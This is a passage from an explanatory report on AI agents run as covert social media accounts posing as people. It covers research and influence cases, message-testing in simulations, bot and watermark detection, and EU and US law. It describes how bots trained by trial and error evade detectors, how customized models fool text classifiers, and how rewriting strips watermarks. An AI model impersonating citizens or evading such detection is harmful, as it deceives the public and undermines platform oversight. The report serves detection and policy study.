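Posting on both sides of the Netanyahu debate is weak evidence of a neutral test, because Russia's Internet Research Agency also had accounts on both sides of the Black Lives Matter debate. The high failure rate doesn't settle the question either, since it could have resulted from a test of the platforms' defenses or from a manipulation campaign that went badly.

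IntelEye's choice of subject is harder to explain as research. Sellek said the company wanted to understand how people could misuse models with weak safeguards and to improve detection. Testing whether DeepSeek follows harmful instructions doesn't require social media accounts. Testing whether platforms catch AI-run accounts does, but those accounts could have talked to one another about something harmless. Neither purpose required replying to voters shortly before an election. The company's explanation may still be true, but even then IntelEye exposed people to more deception than the research seems to have needed.

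Both descriptions could also be partly true. A company might run a real test and later use it to show clients what its agents can do. IntelEye works in surveillance, and The Intercept (2024) reported conflicting claims about the outcome of one of the company's earlier projects. This background is a reason to ask for documents instead of relying on the company's word, though it isn't evidence about the election accounts.

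An influence operation can easily call itself research. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes a Russian one that used a think tank as a front. IntelEye's plans for the results made no difference to the voters who replied to its accounts. Like the people on r/ChangeMyView, they were arguing with programs they took for fellow citizens.

### Copying a real activist

HiSim posts only to its own simulated Twitter, so it doesn't manipulate real users. It does raise ethical problems about the people it copies and how its results might be used. In their ethics statement, Mou and colleagues discuss privacy and the risk of giving people labels they don't want, but not covert influence.

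The software can assign a core user the account type "social bot". An activist wrongly labeled this way would have good reason to object if the label became public, because opponents of a movement often dismiss its members as bots.

Privacy is harder to judge because the tweets were already public. People who post in public expect others to read and quote them, but not to build a program that goes on speaking for them. Such a copy produces new statements about events the activist may never have commented on. Someone could run it hundreds of times to find out what would anger the activist or persuade them to stop posting. The people who stole an Iranian activist's identity treated his contacts in a similar way.

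The problem is especially serious for #MeToo. People who described an assault in October 2017 were answering a call from other survivors, and might be horrified to learn that a program was writing more testimony in their voices. Masking the name, as Mou and colleagues did in the prompt they published, helps only if the remaining details don't identify the person. A very active account with a distinctive bio and a public history of tweets may be easy to find with a search engine.

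HiSim's three datasets each cover two periods, with 300 core users per period, for a total of up to 1,800 people, or fewer if some appear more than once. Asking that many people for permission would be slow but possible. More than 1,000 Americans each agreed to talk for two hours for the 2024 interview-based study. However, prominent politicians and activists would often ignore the request, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused. Asking each person behind SocioVerse2's roughly 10 million user profiles would be impractical.

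Researchers could avoid much of the problem by combining features of several users into one invented persona. They could then no longer check an agent against a particular person, but HiSim's agents barely passed that test anyway. If the aim is to simulate a crowd's average attitude, researchers have little reason to include recognizable individuals.

The intended use of these simulations also deserves more attention than it gets. Mou and colleagues write that protests can escalate into violence, and they want to help people anticipate the effects. Without posting any messages, a city could use such a forecast to keep a march safe, or an authoritarian government could use it to decide which organizers to arrest first.

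Zhang and colleagues observe in the SocioVerse2 report that field experiments are "ethically bounded", while researchers have direct control over a simulated society. That is a good argument for closed simulation, as the Zurich experiment shows. The platform also lets researchers review the work at checkpoints and keeps records that make a study easier to audit. These features protect the quality of a study, but they would be just as useful to someone planning a covert campaign.

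### Could a simulation rehearse a campaign?

An operator could test a different message in each of SocioVerse2's branches and see which shifted the average attitude most before releasing any of them. Companies that sell "synthetic audiences," groups of customers or voters played by language models, offer clients much the same service for slogans and advertisements. Such testing is legal and often harmless, and a movement could use it to improve its own leaflets.

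A manipulator can tolerate more errors in a simulation than a scientist can, although the usual argument that the errors mislead both equally is largely right. A scientist who reports that a message changes minds has to be correct, while a manipulator only has to choose messages better than at random. A bad choice may lead to nothing worse than a post that nobody likes.

The Zurich researchers' knockout tournament shows how this works. With 16 drafts, the winner has to get through four rounds. If the judging model picks the better of two drafts with probability p, and p is the same in every round, then:

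chance that the best draft wins = p⁴

If the judge guesses at random (p = 0.5), the best draft has a 6% chance of being chosen. That chance rises to 13% if the judge is right 60% of the time, and to 41% if it is right 80% of the time. So even a poor judge can be worth using when the drafts cost almost nothing.

But a biased judge can do harm. If simulated people are too polite and reasonable, they may consistently prefer calm arguments that real readers scroll past. With p at 0.4, the best draft's chance of winning falls below 3%, and the operator would do better to choose at random. The operator can't tell which situation applies without checking some results on real people. The Zurich experiment doesn't show whether the tournament helped, because the researchers posted only the winning drafts and no losing ones for comparison.

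Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to test messages directly on the public instead of on simulated people, with swarms that might run "millions" of small comparisons and spread whichever version wins. This would avoid the errors of a simulation, but it requires a large audience. If 1% of viewers like one post and 1.2% like another, an operator would need about 43,000 views of each to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. Most of the fake accounts that companies have exposed got far fewer views than that. Simulations may therefore appeal most to operators with few followers, who are also the least able to check whether the results are right.

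A swarm that tests messages on the public is also experimenting on people without their consent. It could follow the same steps as the Zurich researchers, but without an ethics committee, human review or eventual disclosure.

### The defensive case

Simulated networks are also useful to defenders, who rarely know which accounts on a real platform are fake. In a simulation they created the accounts themselves, so they can count how many fake ones a detector misses and how many simulated ordinary users it wrongly flags. The simulated Telegram mentioned earlier is meant for this kind of testing, which doesn't require deceiving anyone. IntelEye could have done part of its stated research this way.

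A detector trained on simulated accounts may learn the habits of one simulation and then fail against accounts that run on a different model. An attacker can also use the same simulated test to keep changing the accounts until the detector misses them. Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the patterns of real grassroots movements. Abandoning simulated tests would not prevent this, since attackers can build simulations without anyone's help, but the risk is a reason to share the most effective evasion methods with platforms before publishing them.

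### Safeguards for research

Most proposals for doing this research acceptably start with asking permission. The r/ChangeMyView moderators told Retraction Watch that they gladly help researchers who ask first, and listed studies the forum had taken part in. They objected to the Zurich study because the researchers hadn't asked and had manipulated members instead of only observing them. The moderators also noted that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. The Zurich researchers couldn't have learned how real posters would respond that way, but they could have answered some of the same questions.

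The Zurich researchers were right that people behave differently if every comment carries an AI label, but there are options between that and telling nobody. A forum could announce that some accounts will belong to a study over the next six months, and let members opt out. One reader of the Retraction Watch article, drawing on the ethicist Sissela Bok, suggested asking members in general terms whether they would accept this kind of deception. The reader expected most to refuse, but argued that expecting a refusal is never a good reason not to ask.

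Debriefing, or telling people afterward what happened, is weaker than consent but better than telling them nothing. It works well in a laboratory, where the researchers know who took part. On a forum, thousands of people may read a comment without replying, and the researchers have no way to contact them. Every false comment would at least need a visible correction beside it, because after a general announcement months later, readers would still have to work out which of the people they remember were invented.

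Permission from the platform would have prevented the conflict with Reddit, but it shouldn't be a condition for all research, because a company could then block studies that might embarrass it, including studies of how poorly it detects fake accounts. Requiring permission makes more sense for posting than for observing. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, say there is "no question" that the Zurich experiment was unethical, but as their title suggests, they don't want the scandal to end experiments on platforms.

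Disclosure also matters outside research. Schroeder and colleagues accept that personal AI tools could help people take part in public debate, for example by overcoming a language barrier, as long as the tools are clearly disclosed and don't impersonate anyone.

Limits on what researchers release are more controversial, because other scientists need code and data to check a result. Mou and colleagues put HiSim's code and data online, and Zhang and colleagues released SocioVerse2's code, data services and workbench as open source. Withholding the opinion formulas or activist prompts would achieve little, since most of the formulas have been in textbooks and journals for years and an operator can write such a prompt in a few minutes. An operator would find it hard to replace the detailed personas of real people, models fine-tuned to write like them, and any code that gets accounts past a platform's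 defenses. Researchers could share these only with people who explain what they need them for, and publish the rest.

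## Can platforms and researchers tell these accounts from people?

Platforms and researchers can often find a network of fake accounts, but public posts seldom prove that a particular account is fake. The evidence comes from the text of the posts, the behavior of a single account, and coordination among many accounts. Language models have weakened the evidence from text the most. Coordination is harder to hide, but genuine movements coordinate too, so platforms and researchers who look for it can mistake real supporters for fake accounts.

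### The text of a post

Software looks for AI-written text in two main ways. A classifier learns from labeled examples of human and AI writing. A statistical detector measures how predictable the words are, since language models tend to produce more predictable text than people do. A short post gives both methods little text to analyze.

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested detectors on English posts about 11 contested subjects, including #MeToo, abortion and feminism. Each test had equal numbers of real tweets and AI-written posts, so random guessing would score 50%. A classifier trained on posts from the model it had to detect was 99.9% accurate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, but about 72% accurate for a version of GPT-4o customized to sound like social media users.

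Someone investigating a covert account wouldn't have labeled posts from its model to train a detector on. Detectors without such training did little better than chance on customized models. GPTZero, a commercial detector, was about 94% accurate on ordinary GPT-4o and 49% accurate on the customized version. These tests don't cover the leading models of late 2026, but those write better than GPT-4o and are unlikely to be easier to detect.

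Even a perfect text detector could show only whether a model wrote a post, not whether the account was deceptive. A real protester may use a model to write in a second language, a use that Dawkins and colleagues defend. Employees of Russia's Internet Research Agency wrote their own posts, so a detector would have correctly labeled those posts human without revealing the deception.

### A botnet that gave itself away

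One of the first large networks known to have used a language model was discovered because its operator was careless. In 2023, ChatGPT often refused requests with a stock sentence that began by identifying it as an AI language model, and some Twitter accounts posted these refusals as ordinary tweets.

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched for the telltale phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found 9,112 accounts that had posted it. Most were probably not bots, since 76 of a sample of 100 seemed to belong to people sharing text written by ChatGPT. Some of the others kept linking to the same three suspicious websites. The researchers followed those links to identify a network of 1,140 accounts, which they named "fox8" after one of the sites.

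The fox8 accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency rather than trying to influence a movement. They used stolen selfies and followed and replied to one another. Individually, the accounts looked normal enough that Botometer, a well-known bot-detection tool, missed nearly all of them. Botometer uses more than 1,000 features of an account, but its makers had trained it before ChatGPT existed.

Text detectors didn't solve the problem either. GPTZero gave even the refusals a near-zero probability of being machine-written. OpenAI's detector, released that January, did better. When Yang and Menczer averaged its scores for each account and chose the best cutoff, they got an F1 of 0.84 on a dataset that was half bots and half people. That figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the cutoff using the same accounts they tested it on.

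The researchers then tried the method on 1,986 randomly selected Twitter accounts, and it flagged 815, or 41%. They inspected the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. Very short tweets caused many of the mistakes; for example, "Thank you" and "amen" both scored above the cutoff.

Finding fox8 took luck, because it depended on the operator using a model that refused some requests and then publishing the refusals without noticing. Yang and Menczer call the network "likely the tip of the iceberg" and expect other operators to be more careful. Many open-weight models also have weaker safeguards, so they produce fewer refusals that an operator could post by mistake.

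### The behavior of one account

An account leaves traces besides its text, such as its age, its follower count, and how often it posts, replies and shares. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combines these traces with the text. It writes an account's history as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply, then compresses the string as if making a zip file. ORPORPORP compresses well because it repeats, so an account whose history compresses unusually well may be automated. *TRACE-Bot* also uses the results of two AI-text detectors.

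The system was right 98.46% of the time on a dataset built from fox8 and 97.50% of the time on BotSim-24, which comes from a simulation. These scores are impressive, but the tests were rather easy. The fox8 tweets are from around 2023 and mostly about cryptocurrency, while the human tweets in the same dataset were collected years before ChatGPT. A program could do well partly by telling new tweets about cryptocurrency from old tweets about other subjects.

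Detectors are much less accurate on bots unlike those they were trained on. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, used data from a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network, where 80 of the 305 accounts were bots. The bots had been trained by trial and error to spread opinions while avoiding a detector. Six versions of two conventional detectors, trained on standard collections of bots, were 38% to 56% accurate. Four language models, prompted with a few examples, scored between 48% and 53%. One of these models caught 95% of the bots, but it labelled almost every account a bot.

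### Can people do better?

Dawkins and colleagues asked 250 people to judge single posts. Participants were right 61% of the time for ordinary GPT-4o and 54% for the customized version. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants who read whole Reddit discussions failed to pick out the human one 39% of the time. Longer threads didn't make the task noticeably easier. Some participants noticed that the AI users agreed with one another too much and avoided taking clear positions.

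Of the 225 people recruited for the five-day experiment, 86 took an active part, and every day they could report accounts they suspected. La Gatta and colleagues pooled the reports, giving more weight to people who had proved accurate. About 67% of the accounts flagged this way were bots, a higher share than most of the software achieved, but the method found only 51% of the bots. Nobody had reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 bots. A platform would also have to work out whose reports to trust, because it wouldn't already know which accounts were fake, as the researchers did.

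Participants got no better at spotting bots over the five days, though nobody told them whether their reports were correct. Several reports were more reliable than one. Of the accounts with a single report, 47% were bots, compared with 86% of those with four, but only seven accounts had exactly four. People and software tended to suspect different accounts, and combining their judgments worked better than relying on either alone.

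### Unlikely similarity among many accounts

Two strangers may well share the same photograph, but they are much less likely to share the same twenty, or to use five hashtags in the same order on the same day. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a general method. The researcher picks a kind of trace, such as images, links, wording or posting times, and records which accounts left which traces. A program then draws a network linking accounts whose traces are unexpectedly similar, and clusters of linked accounts are suspected of coordination.

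For images, one measure of likeness is:

similarity = images both accounts posted ÷ images either account posted

If two accounts post ten images each and eight appear on both, they have posted twelve different images in total, so their similarity is 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. For other traces, the researchers gave less weight to popular items, since thousands of unconnected people may share the same viral tweet.

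Pacheco and colleagues analyzed tweets about the Hong Kong protests, keeping only the strongest 1% of links between accounts. They flagged 315 of 2,945 accounts as suspicious, in one cluster that supported the protests and two that opposed them. But this cutoff would flag some accounts even if none were coordinating, so they recommend inspecting the clusters by hand. They also say their method can't tell whether coordination is malicious or automated. A bot detector rated many of the coordinated accounts they found as human-like.

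This approach suits networks like fox8, whose accounts seemed normal individually but were too alike as a group. Each followed about 13 others in the network, with little variation, whereas the number of followers usually varies widely among real people. They were also about 12 times as likely to reply to one another as people in a comparison group who had tweeted the same AI phrase.

Varied, model-written text weakens signals that depend on copying, such as the repeated sentences that exposed many older networks. *TeleTwin* measured the effect by planting fictional campaigns in a collection of real Telegram messages. Detectors for identical text, shared links or simultaneous posting worked very well on campaigns that left the trace they were designed to find, but performed close to chance on the rest.

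Comparing the meaning of posts worked better. It identified every busy campaign almost perfectly, even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. In the quietest campaigns, however, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one fake. To catch 80% of the fake channels in one of these campaigns, the detector also had to flag almost 17% of the real ones. The test included up to 195 real channels, so finding 8 fakes meant flagging about 32 real channels.

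Operators can leave other kinds of traces. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes accounts that used a variety of AI-generated voices, probably to avoid detection, but were still detectable because they posted identical sequences of hashtags. In one network of 68 accounts, 98% of possible pairs were linked. Operators will adapt to published detection methods, so a trace that is useful now may not be next year.

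### Why most flagged accounts can be real

A detector can be right about most accounts and still be wrong about most of those it flags. Suppose 1% of 10,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fake ones and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones. It catches 95 of the 100 fakes. But it also flags 495 of the 9,900 real accounts, so only 95 of the 590 flagged accounts, about 16%, are fake. In general:

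share of flagged accounts that are fake = p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × w)

Here p is the share of all accounts that are fake, c is the share of fakes the detector catches, and w is the share of real accounts it wrongly flags. The table applies the formula to 10,000 accounts, with c fixed at 95%.

| Fake accounts in the population | Real accounts wrongly flagged | Fakes flagged | Real accounts flagged | Flagged accounts that are fake |
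|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1% | 5% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% | 20% | 95 | 1,980 | 5% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 95 | 10 | 91% |

Many published accuracy figures come from datasets with as many bots as people, like the one in the first row. If Wang and colleagues' system kept its 98.46% accuracy on both fake and real accounts, but only 1% of accounts were fake, about 39% of the accounts it flagged would be fake. An investigator could still use that list, but it would be a poor basis for automatic suspensions because most of the accounts on it would belong to real people.

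A second test can help a lot if it uses different evidence. Suppose an investigator runs the 590 flagged accounts through another detector that has the same error rates but makes its mistakes independently of the first. It would flag about 90 fakes and 25 real accounts, so 78% of the accounts flagged by both detectors would be fake.

Two tests often make related mistakes, especially when applied to a movement. If organizers ask supporters to post a slogan at noon, a detector based on wording and one based on timing will both wrongly flag the people who do it. The second test then seems to confirm the first but adds almost no evidence.

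### When real supporters look like bots

When Alyssa Milano asked people to reply "me too", they did so within hours. A detector that used only the wording and timing of the #MeToo posts would have found overwhelming evidence of coordination. The posts were coordinated, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that the accounts were fake. Pacheco and colleagues make the same point about movements that use hashtags together to raise awareness, and Schroeder and colleagues note that genuine grassroots activity often comes in sudden bursts.

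If a movement's day of action raises the share of real accounts wrongly flagged from 5% to 20%, only about 5% of the flagged accounts are fake (third row of the table). The 20% is an assumption, but detectors do make more mistakes about some communities than others. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026) gives the example of r/CredibleDefense, a small Reddit forum about military affairs. Its posts looked unusually similar because its members share a technical vocabulary, not because anyone coordinated them.

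These errors can also affect some political groups more than others, and the choice of detector may determine which. In the hardest *TeleTwin* test, the detector that compared meanings wrongly flagged 30% of the channels offering alternative views on geopolitics, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. A detector that compared wording flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels during the Iran-Israel war of June 2025 and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. There were only eight Israeli channels, so the exact figures mean little.

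People whom a campaign has persuaded are at particular risk of being mistaken for fake accounts. *TeleTwin* includes a simulation in which language models played real channels that could see the planted messages. Some of these channels repeated a false claim in their own words, and the detectors then flagged many of them along with the fakes. On a real platform, detectors could also flag an activist who honestly repeats something an operator made up.

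Platforms and researchers could look only for automation. *A Synchronized Action Framework for Responsible Detection of Coordination on Social Media* (2021) argues that grassroots organizers are unlikely to automate their messages and usually rely on personal contact, so a search for automated coordination should mostly spare them. It also recommends human review to correct the software's mistakes. But activists do sometimes automate. When Pacheco and colleagues compared the hashtags accounts used on one day in 2018, the largest cluster they found had 404 accounts, all posting through an app called Backfire Trump. The app tweeted at President Trump about gun deaths on behalf of its users, who may well have been sincere even though their posts were automated.

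### The claim about Yandex

People can falsely accuse accounts of being bots without using a detector. In October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centers belonging to Yandex, a Russian internet company. Bernard (2026), in *Les bots pro-AfD s'éteignent... après la destruction de datacenters en Russie*, reported on October 12 that internet users had noticed a sudden drop in activity from accounts supporting Donald Trump and the AfD, a far-right German party. Many people concluded that the accounts had been Russian bots running on Yandex's computers. According to a report listed in America 2.0's *The Russian Bot Collapse Report* (2026), Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelenskyy also said the strikes had crippled pro-Kremlin bots.

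The main evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, a company that helps websites recognize and block automated traffic. It showed "bot" traffic from Yandex's network falling almost to zero on October 11. But as Holnburger (2026) explains in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine*, the chart counts visits to websites by known operators' automated programs, such as those that collect pages for a search engine. People had confused these bots with automated accounts on social media. The chart does not count posts on X or Facebook, which Cloudflare has no good way to measure.

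The other evidence was also weak. Deilmann (2026), in *Gekaufte Mehrheit*, cites a data expert who had seen accounts suddenly fall silent, but adds that nobody has produced figures that establish a link and that many pro-Kremlin networks operate outside Russia. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*, reports that LetsData, a company that monitors disinformation, found that Russia-linked networks had kept their usual weekly rhythm. October 11 was a Sunday, so if accounts normally post less at weekends, comparing that day with the previous Friday would show a drop that had nothing to do with the strikes.

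None of this proves that every Russian account stayed online. A fair test would start with a list of suspected accounts drawn up before the strikes, because adding accounts that went quiet would guarantee finding that suspected accounts went quiet. It would then compare their posts with those from earlier Sundays, and do the same for ordinary accounts.

The AfD has millions of real voters, and some of them must have posted nothing that Sunday. People who already believed that the party's online support was fake could treat their silence as proof. Schroeder and colleagues warn that people may deliberately make false accusations of this kind to discredit individuals. The same accusation would work against #MeToo or Black Lives Matter, especially members who post under pseudonyms.

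### What only platforms and developers can see

Platforms have nonpublic records that show which device and internet connection opened an account, whether the same phone number or payment card appears on others, and whether one person seems to be switching among fifty profiles. These records don't depend on how well the accounts write. Meta says its detection works however convincing the AI-generated content is, and that it removes networks for deception and coordination, regardless of their message. Such records can also expose accounts that have never posted, like many of the mass-produced ones Meta found in Pakistan.

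Signals such as a shared internet connection or a hidden location can still mislead, because volunteers in a campaign office may use the same connection and activists under an authoritarian government have good reason to hide where they are. Enforcement also tends to move operators elsewhere instead of stopping them. After years of removals, the people behind Doppelganger, a persistent Russian campaign, split it into several smaller ones. Meta thinks defenders still have an advantage but probably won't keep it indefinitely.

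Companies that run language models see the accounts being prepared. A platform sees a hundred profiles, while the model's developer may see one customer asking for a hundred biographies and then for comments to suit each of them. The developer also has payment details, login times and the language of the instructions. Such records helped Anthropic and OpenAI expose several of the operations described earlier. Combining a developer's records with a platform's gives the most complete view of an operation.

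An operator who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private computers sends nothing to the company that made it, so the company has no prompts to review and no customer to ban. If the operator rents computers, the rental company has a name and a payment record, but usually no reason to look at what the model writes. The platform can still see the accounts, so it has most of the responsibility for finding them.

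### What outside researchers have lost

Outsiders need data to check what the companies announce, and they have less of it than they did a few years ago. Yang and Menczer found the fox8 botnet by searching all of Twitter's public posts through an interface the company offered researchers. By the time they published, Twitter had ended free access, and they warned that it might become impossible to repeat their analysis or find new botnets the same way. Dawkins and colleagues had to take their human tweets from collections that other researchers had made before the change. As these collections age, detectors trained on them learn from increasingly outdated examples of how people write.

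Some platforms have never published much data on the networks they remove, and Telegram publishes none. Even when a platform does publish such data, researchers who use it to train or test a detector learn mainly about the kinds of accounts the platform can already catch.

Simulated networks can't fully replace the missing data. When *TeleTwin* ran its campaigns inside a wholly simulated Telegram, every detector failed. The simulated channels all ran on the same model and reacted to the same news in similar words, so they scored about 40 times higher for similarity than real channels. The planted campaigns didn't stand out because the ordinary simulated channels already looked like a campaign. If more people let models write their posts, real platforms could have the same problem.

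European Union law lets researchers request both public and internal platform data. But Holnburger reports that the procedures are designed for specific research projects and often take a long time, and that platforms frequently reject applications. The story about the Yandex bots spread within about a day, so a researcher who applied for the data that morning would have had almost no chance of getting it while people were still arguing about the claim.

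## What rules apply, and what further safeguards are proposed?

An undisclosed AI account that poses as an activist breaks the terms of service of most large platforms. It may also break the law, depending on where its readers are, who runs it and whether it is trying to influence a vote. European Union law now requires most professional operators to disclose that they are using AI. The United States has no general law against such accounts, so prosecutors have relied on laws written for other purposes.

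An invented example shows how the rules differ. A profile on X describes a volunteer who drives women to abortion clinics, but no such volunteer exists. A language-model agent writes the posts and answers anyone who replies, and nothing on the profile mentions AI.

| Who runs the account | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign state | Has to disclose the AI, but fines are hard to collect | Breaks sanctions law if it is under sanctions and buys American services |
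| Domestic campaign | Has to disclose the AI, and to label posts that count as political advertising | Breaks California's bot law if it tries to sway a vote there |
| Company | Same as a campaign | Breaks California's bot law if it tries to sway a vote or sell something there |
| University | May be exempt from disclosure if research is the only purpose | No special AI rule, but research-ethics rules usually apply |

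### Disclosure in the European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which contains the main disclosure rules, has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) simplified other parts of the Act that July. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only grace period gave developers of systems already on the market until December 2 to start marking AI-generated content.

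The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system, from deployers, who use one professionally. If a system interacts with people, its provider must design it so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Providers must also mark the output in a way that software can detect. Deployers must label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list AI bots on social networks among the systems that must identify themselves. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. A notice in the terms of service isn't enough, and the agent must also say what it is if someone asks. The clinic volunteer would not meet any of these requirements.

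It is less clear whether the rule covers likes. Before the guidelines came out, the research organization GovAI warned in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* that people could mistake synthetic likes and shares for genuine opinion, and that Article 50 might not require labels for them. The guidelines count some actions as interaction, but only if the exchange has a "genuine conversational or responsive character." A reply clearly meets this condition, but likes alone may not, even in large numbers.

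Deployers don't have to label a text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. A covert operator couldn't easily use this exception. The European Commission expects the reviewer to know the subject and check the facts, and expects the person responsible to publish their name or role, along with contact details.

A private citizen who runs the volunteer's account as a hobby does not have to label its posts, because the Act exempts deployers whose use is purely personal. The company that supplied the AI system still has to build in the disclosure.

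The research exemption covers systems that researchers develop and use only for science. Under the guidelines, for example, researchers testing whether people can tell an AI from a human in conversation don't have to tell participants that they are talking to an AI. An experiment like the University of Zurich's on Reddit might qualify, although its use of commercial models makes this uncertain. Data-protection law would still apply to the guesses about users' ethnicity and politics. IntelEye would be harder to exempt, since that would require showing that its only purpose was scientific.

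Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a marketing firm with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. Many of the operators that Anthropic and Meta have exposed were private firms, and a large client could cover a fine of that size. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and they would have to find the firm before they could fine it.

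The guidelines are also not binding, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on what Article 50 means. In July the Commission approved only the guidelines' content. They apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

### Can a hidden mark identify a post?

In August 2026 Anthropic explained how it would mark text from Claude, according to Uuk (2026), in *The Watermarking Era*. One well-known way to watermark text is to divide the vocabulary at random into two halves at each step and make the model slightly prefer words from one half. Readers notice nothing, but software that knows the halves can count the preferred words. Unmarked text should contain about 50% of them. The strength of the evidence is:

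z = (preferred words − n ÷ 2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2)

Here n is the number of words. If 65% of the words in a marked text come from the preferred half, z is 6 for a 400-word text, and about one in a billion unmarked texts would score as high. For a 40-word post, z is only 1.9, and about 4% of unmarked posts would score as high. These marks therefore work much better for articles than for replies on X. An operator can also weaken them by having a second, unmarked model rewrite the post.

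### What platforms owe under European law

The Digital Services Act (DSA) makes large platforms responsible for risks that many accounts create together. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* explains that platforms with more than 45 million EU users must assess and reduce "systemic risks," including risks to elections and civic debate. The Act's text, reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, requires them to consider "inauthentic use or automated exploitation of the service." X would not break the law just by failing to notice one fake volunteer, but it might if it had never seriously examined the risk of thousands.

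According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), Reddit joined the list of very large platforms in August 2026. If researchers repeated the Zurich experiment today, Reddit would have these duties too.

The list of risks is broad and ambiguous, as *The Politics of Risk* points out. This lets regulators respond to new kinds of manipulation without waiting for a new law, but it also makes it hard for platforms to know when they have done enough. Some platforms may remove real activists as a precaution.

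Enforcement so far has concerned easier cases. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) lists deceptive blue checkmarks and an inadequate advertising archive among the violations. The Commission also objected to X's obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. *European Commission imposes first fine under the DSA* (2025), a summary by the Polish regulator UKE, notes that the law doesn't require platforms to verify users. X was fined partly for selling a badge that looked like verification. Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government has said it will support Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine.

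A newer case is more relevant to covert accounts. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on December 3, criticizes Meta for failing to detect fake accounts that posted large numbers of scam advertisements, often automatically. Meta can still respond, and the maximum fine is 6% of its worldwide turnover. But a scam has identifiable victims and usually breaks other laws, while an account posing as a clinic volunteer may express a legal opinion.

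The DSA also gives outsiders ways to check what platforms do. Article 40 gives approved researchers access to data for studying systemic risks, and Botero Arcila, Ramaciotti and Cabale (2026), in *Seeing in the dark*, argue for interpreting this right broadly. Large platforms must also publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found these documents so long and legalistic that their outlet built an AI search tool to help people use them.

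A separate regulation on political advertising has applied since October 2025. It requires a label and the sponsor's name on messages meant to influence a vote or legislation, if they are paid for, produced in-house or part of a campaign. Personal opinions are exempt. If a campaign's staff ran the volunteer's account to influence an abortion referendum, her posts would probably count as unlabeled political advertising. The regulation also bars non-EU sponsors from political advertising during the three months before a vote. Meta and Google responded by ending political advertising in the EU, which removed a legal way for honest campaigns to reach voters but did not stop fake accounts.

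### Why American law leaves more room

California's bot law, in effect since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable under the law. The law applies if the clinic volunteer urges Californians to vote for a ballot measure, but probably not if she argues about abortion in general.

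The law defines a bot as an account whose posts are all, or nearly all, "not the result of a person," so an operator who approves every post could claim that a person was responsible. The law also does not require platforms to look for bots.

Constitutional protection of speech explains much of this restraint. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court sided with a woman who had handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax, and called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority." In 2012 it struck down a law against lying about military medals, because a statement doesn't lose protection just for being false.

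The Court has not decided how these principles apply to an AI account with an invented life story. McIntyre withheld her name, whereas the operator of the volunteer's account invents a witness. But novelists and satirists also invent people, and the operator has a right to speak. A law that required only the label "automated" would probably fare better in court than one that required the operator's name. Under the European guidelines, agents should also disclose whom they act for. That would help expose a lobbying firm, but it could endanger an activist who uses an openly automated account to report on police violence.

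Foreign operators abroad have no First Amendment rights, but the Supreme Court recognized in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive foreign political material. The federal ban on foreign spending in elections generally doesn't cover arguments about issues, so a foreign state could argue about abortion through the volunteer without violating the ban. Someone in the US who ran her on the state's behalf might have to register as a foreign agent.

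### The 2024 domain seizure

The United States disrupted one Russian AI-assisted bot farm by seizing two internet domains. An editor at RT, Russia's state broadcaster, had organized the development of the bot farm's software, and an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, led the organization that used it. The Justice Department (2024) announced the seizure on July 9, along with a search of 968 accounts on X. One account, in the name of a supposed Minneapolis resident, posted a video of President Putin discussing Russia's wartime gifts of territory to its neighbors.

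To get email addresses for registering their accounts, the operators bought the domains mlrtr.com and otanmail.com from Namecheap, an American company, and used them to run private email servers. According to CyberScoop, a court in Arizona issued two warrants ordering Namecheap to redirect the domains to servers that the FBI controlled. X had already suspended many of the accounts, and it voluntarily suspended the rest.

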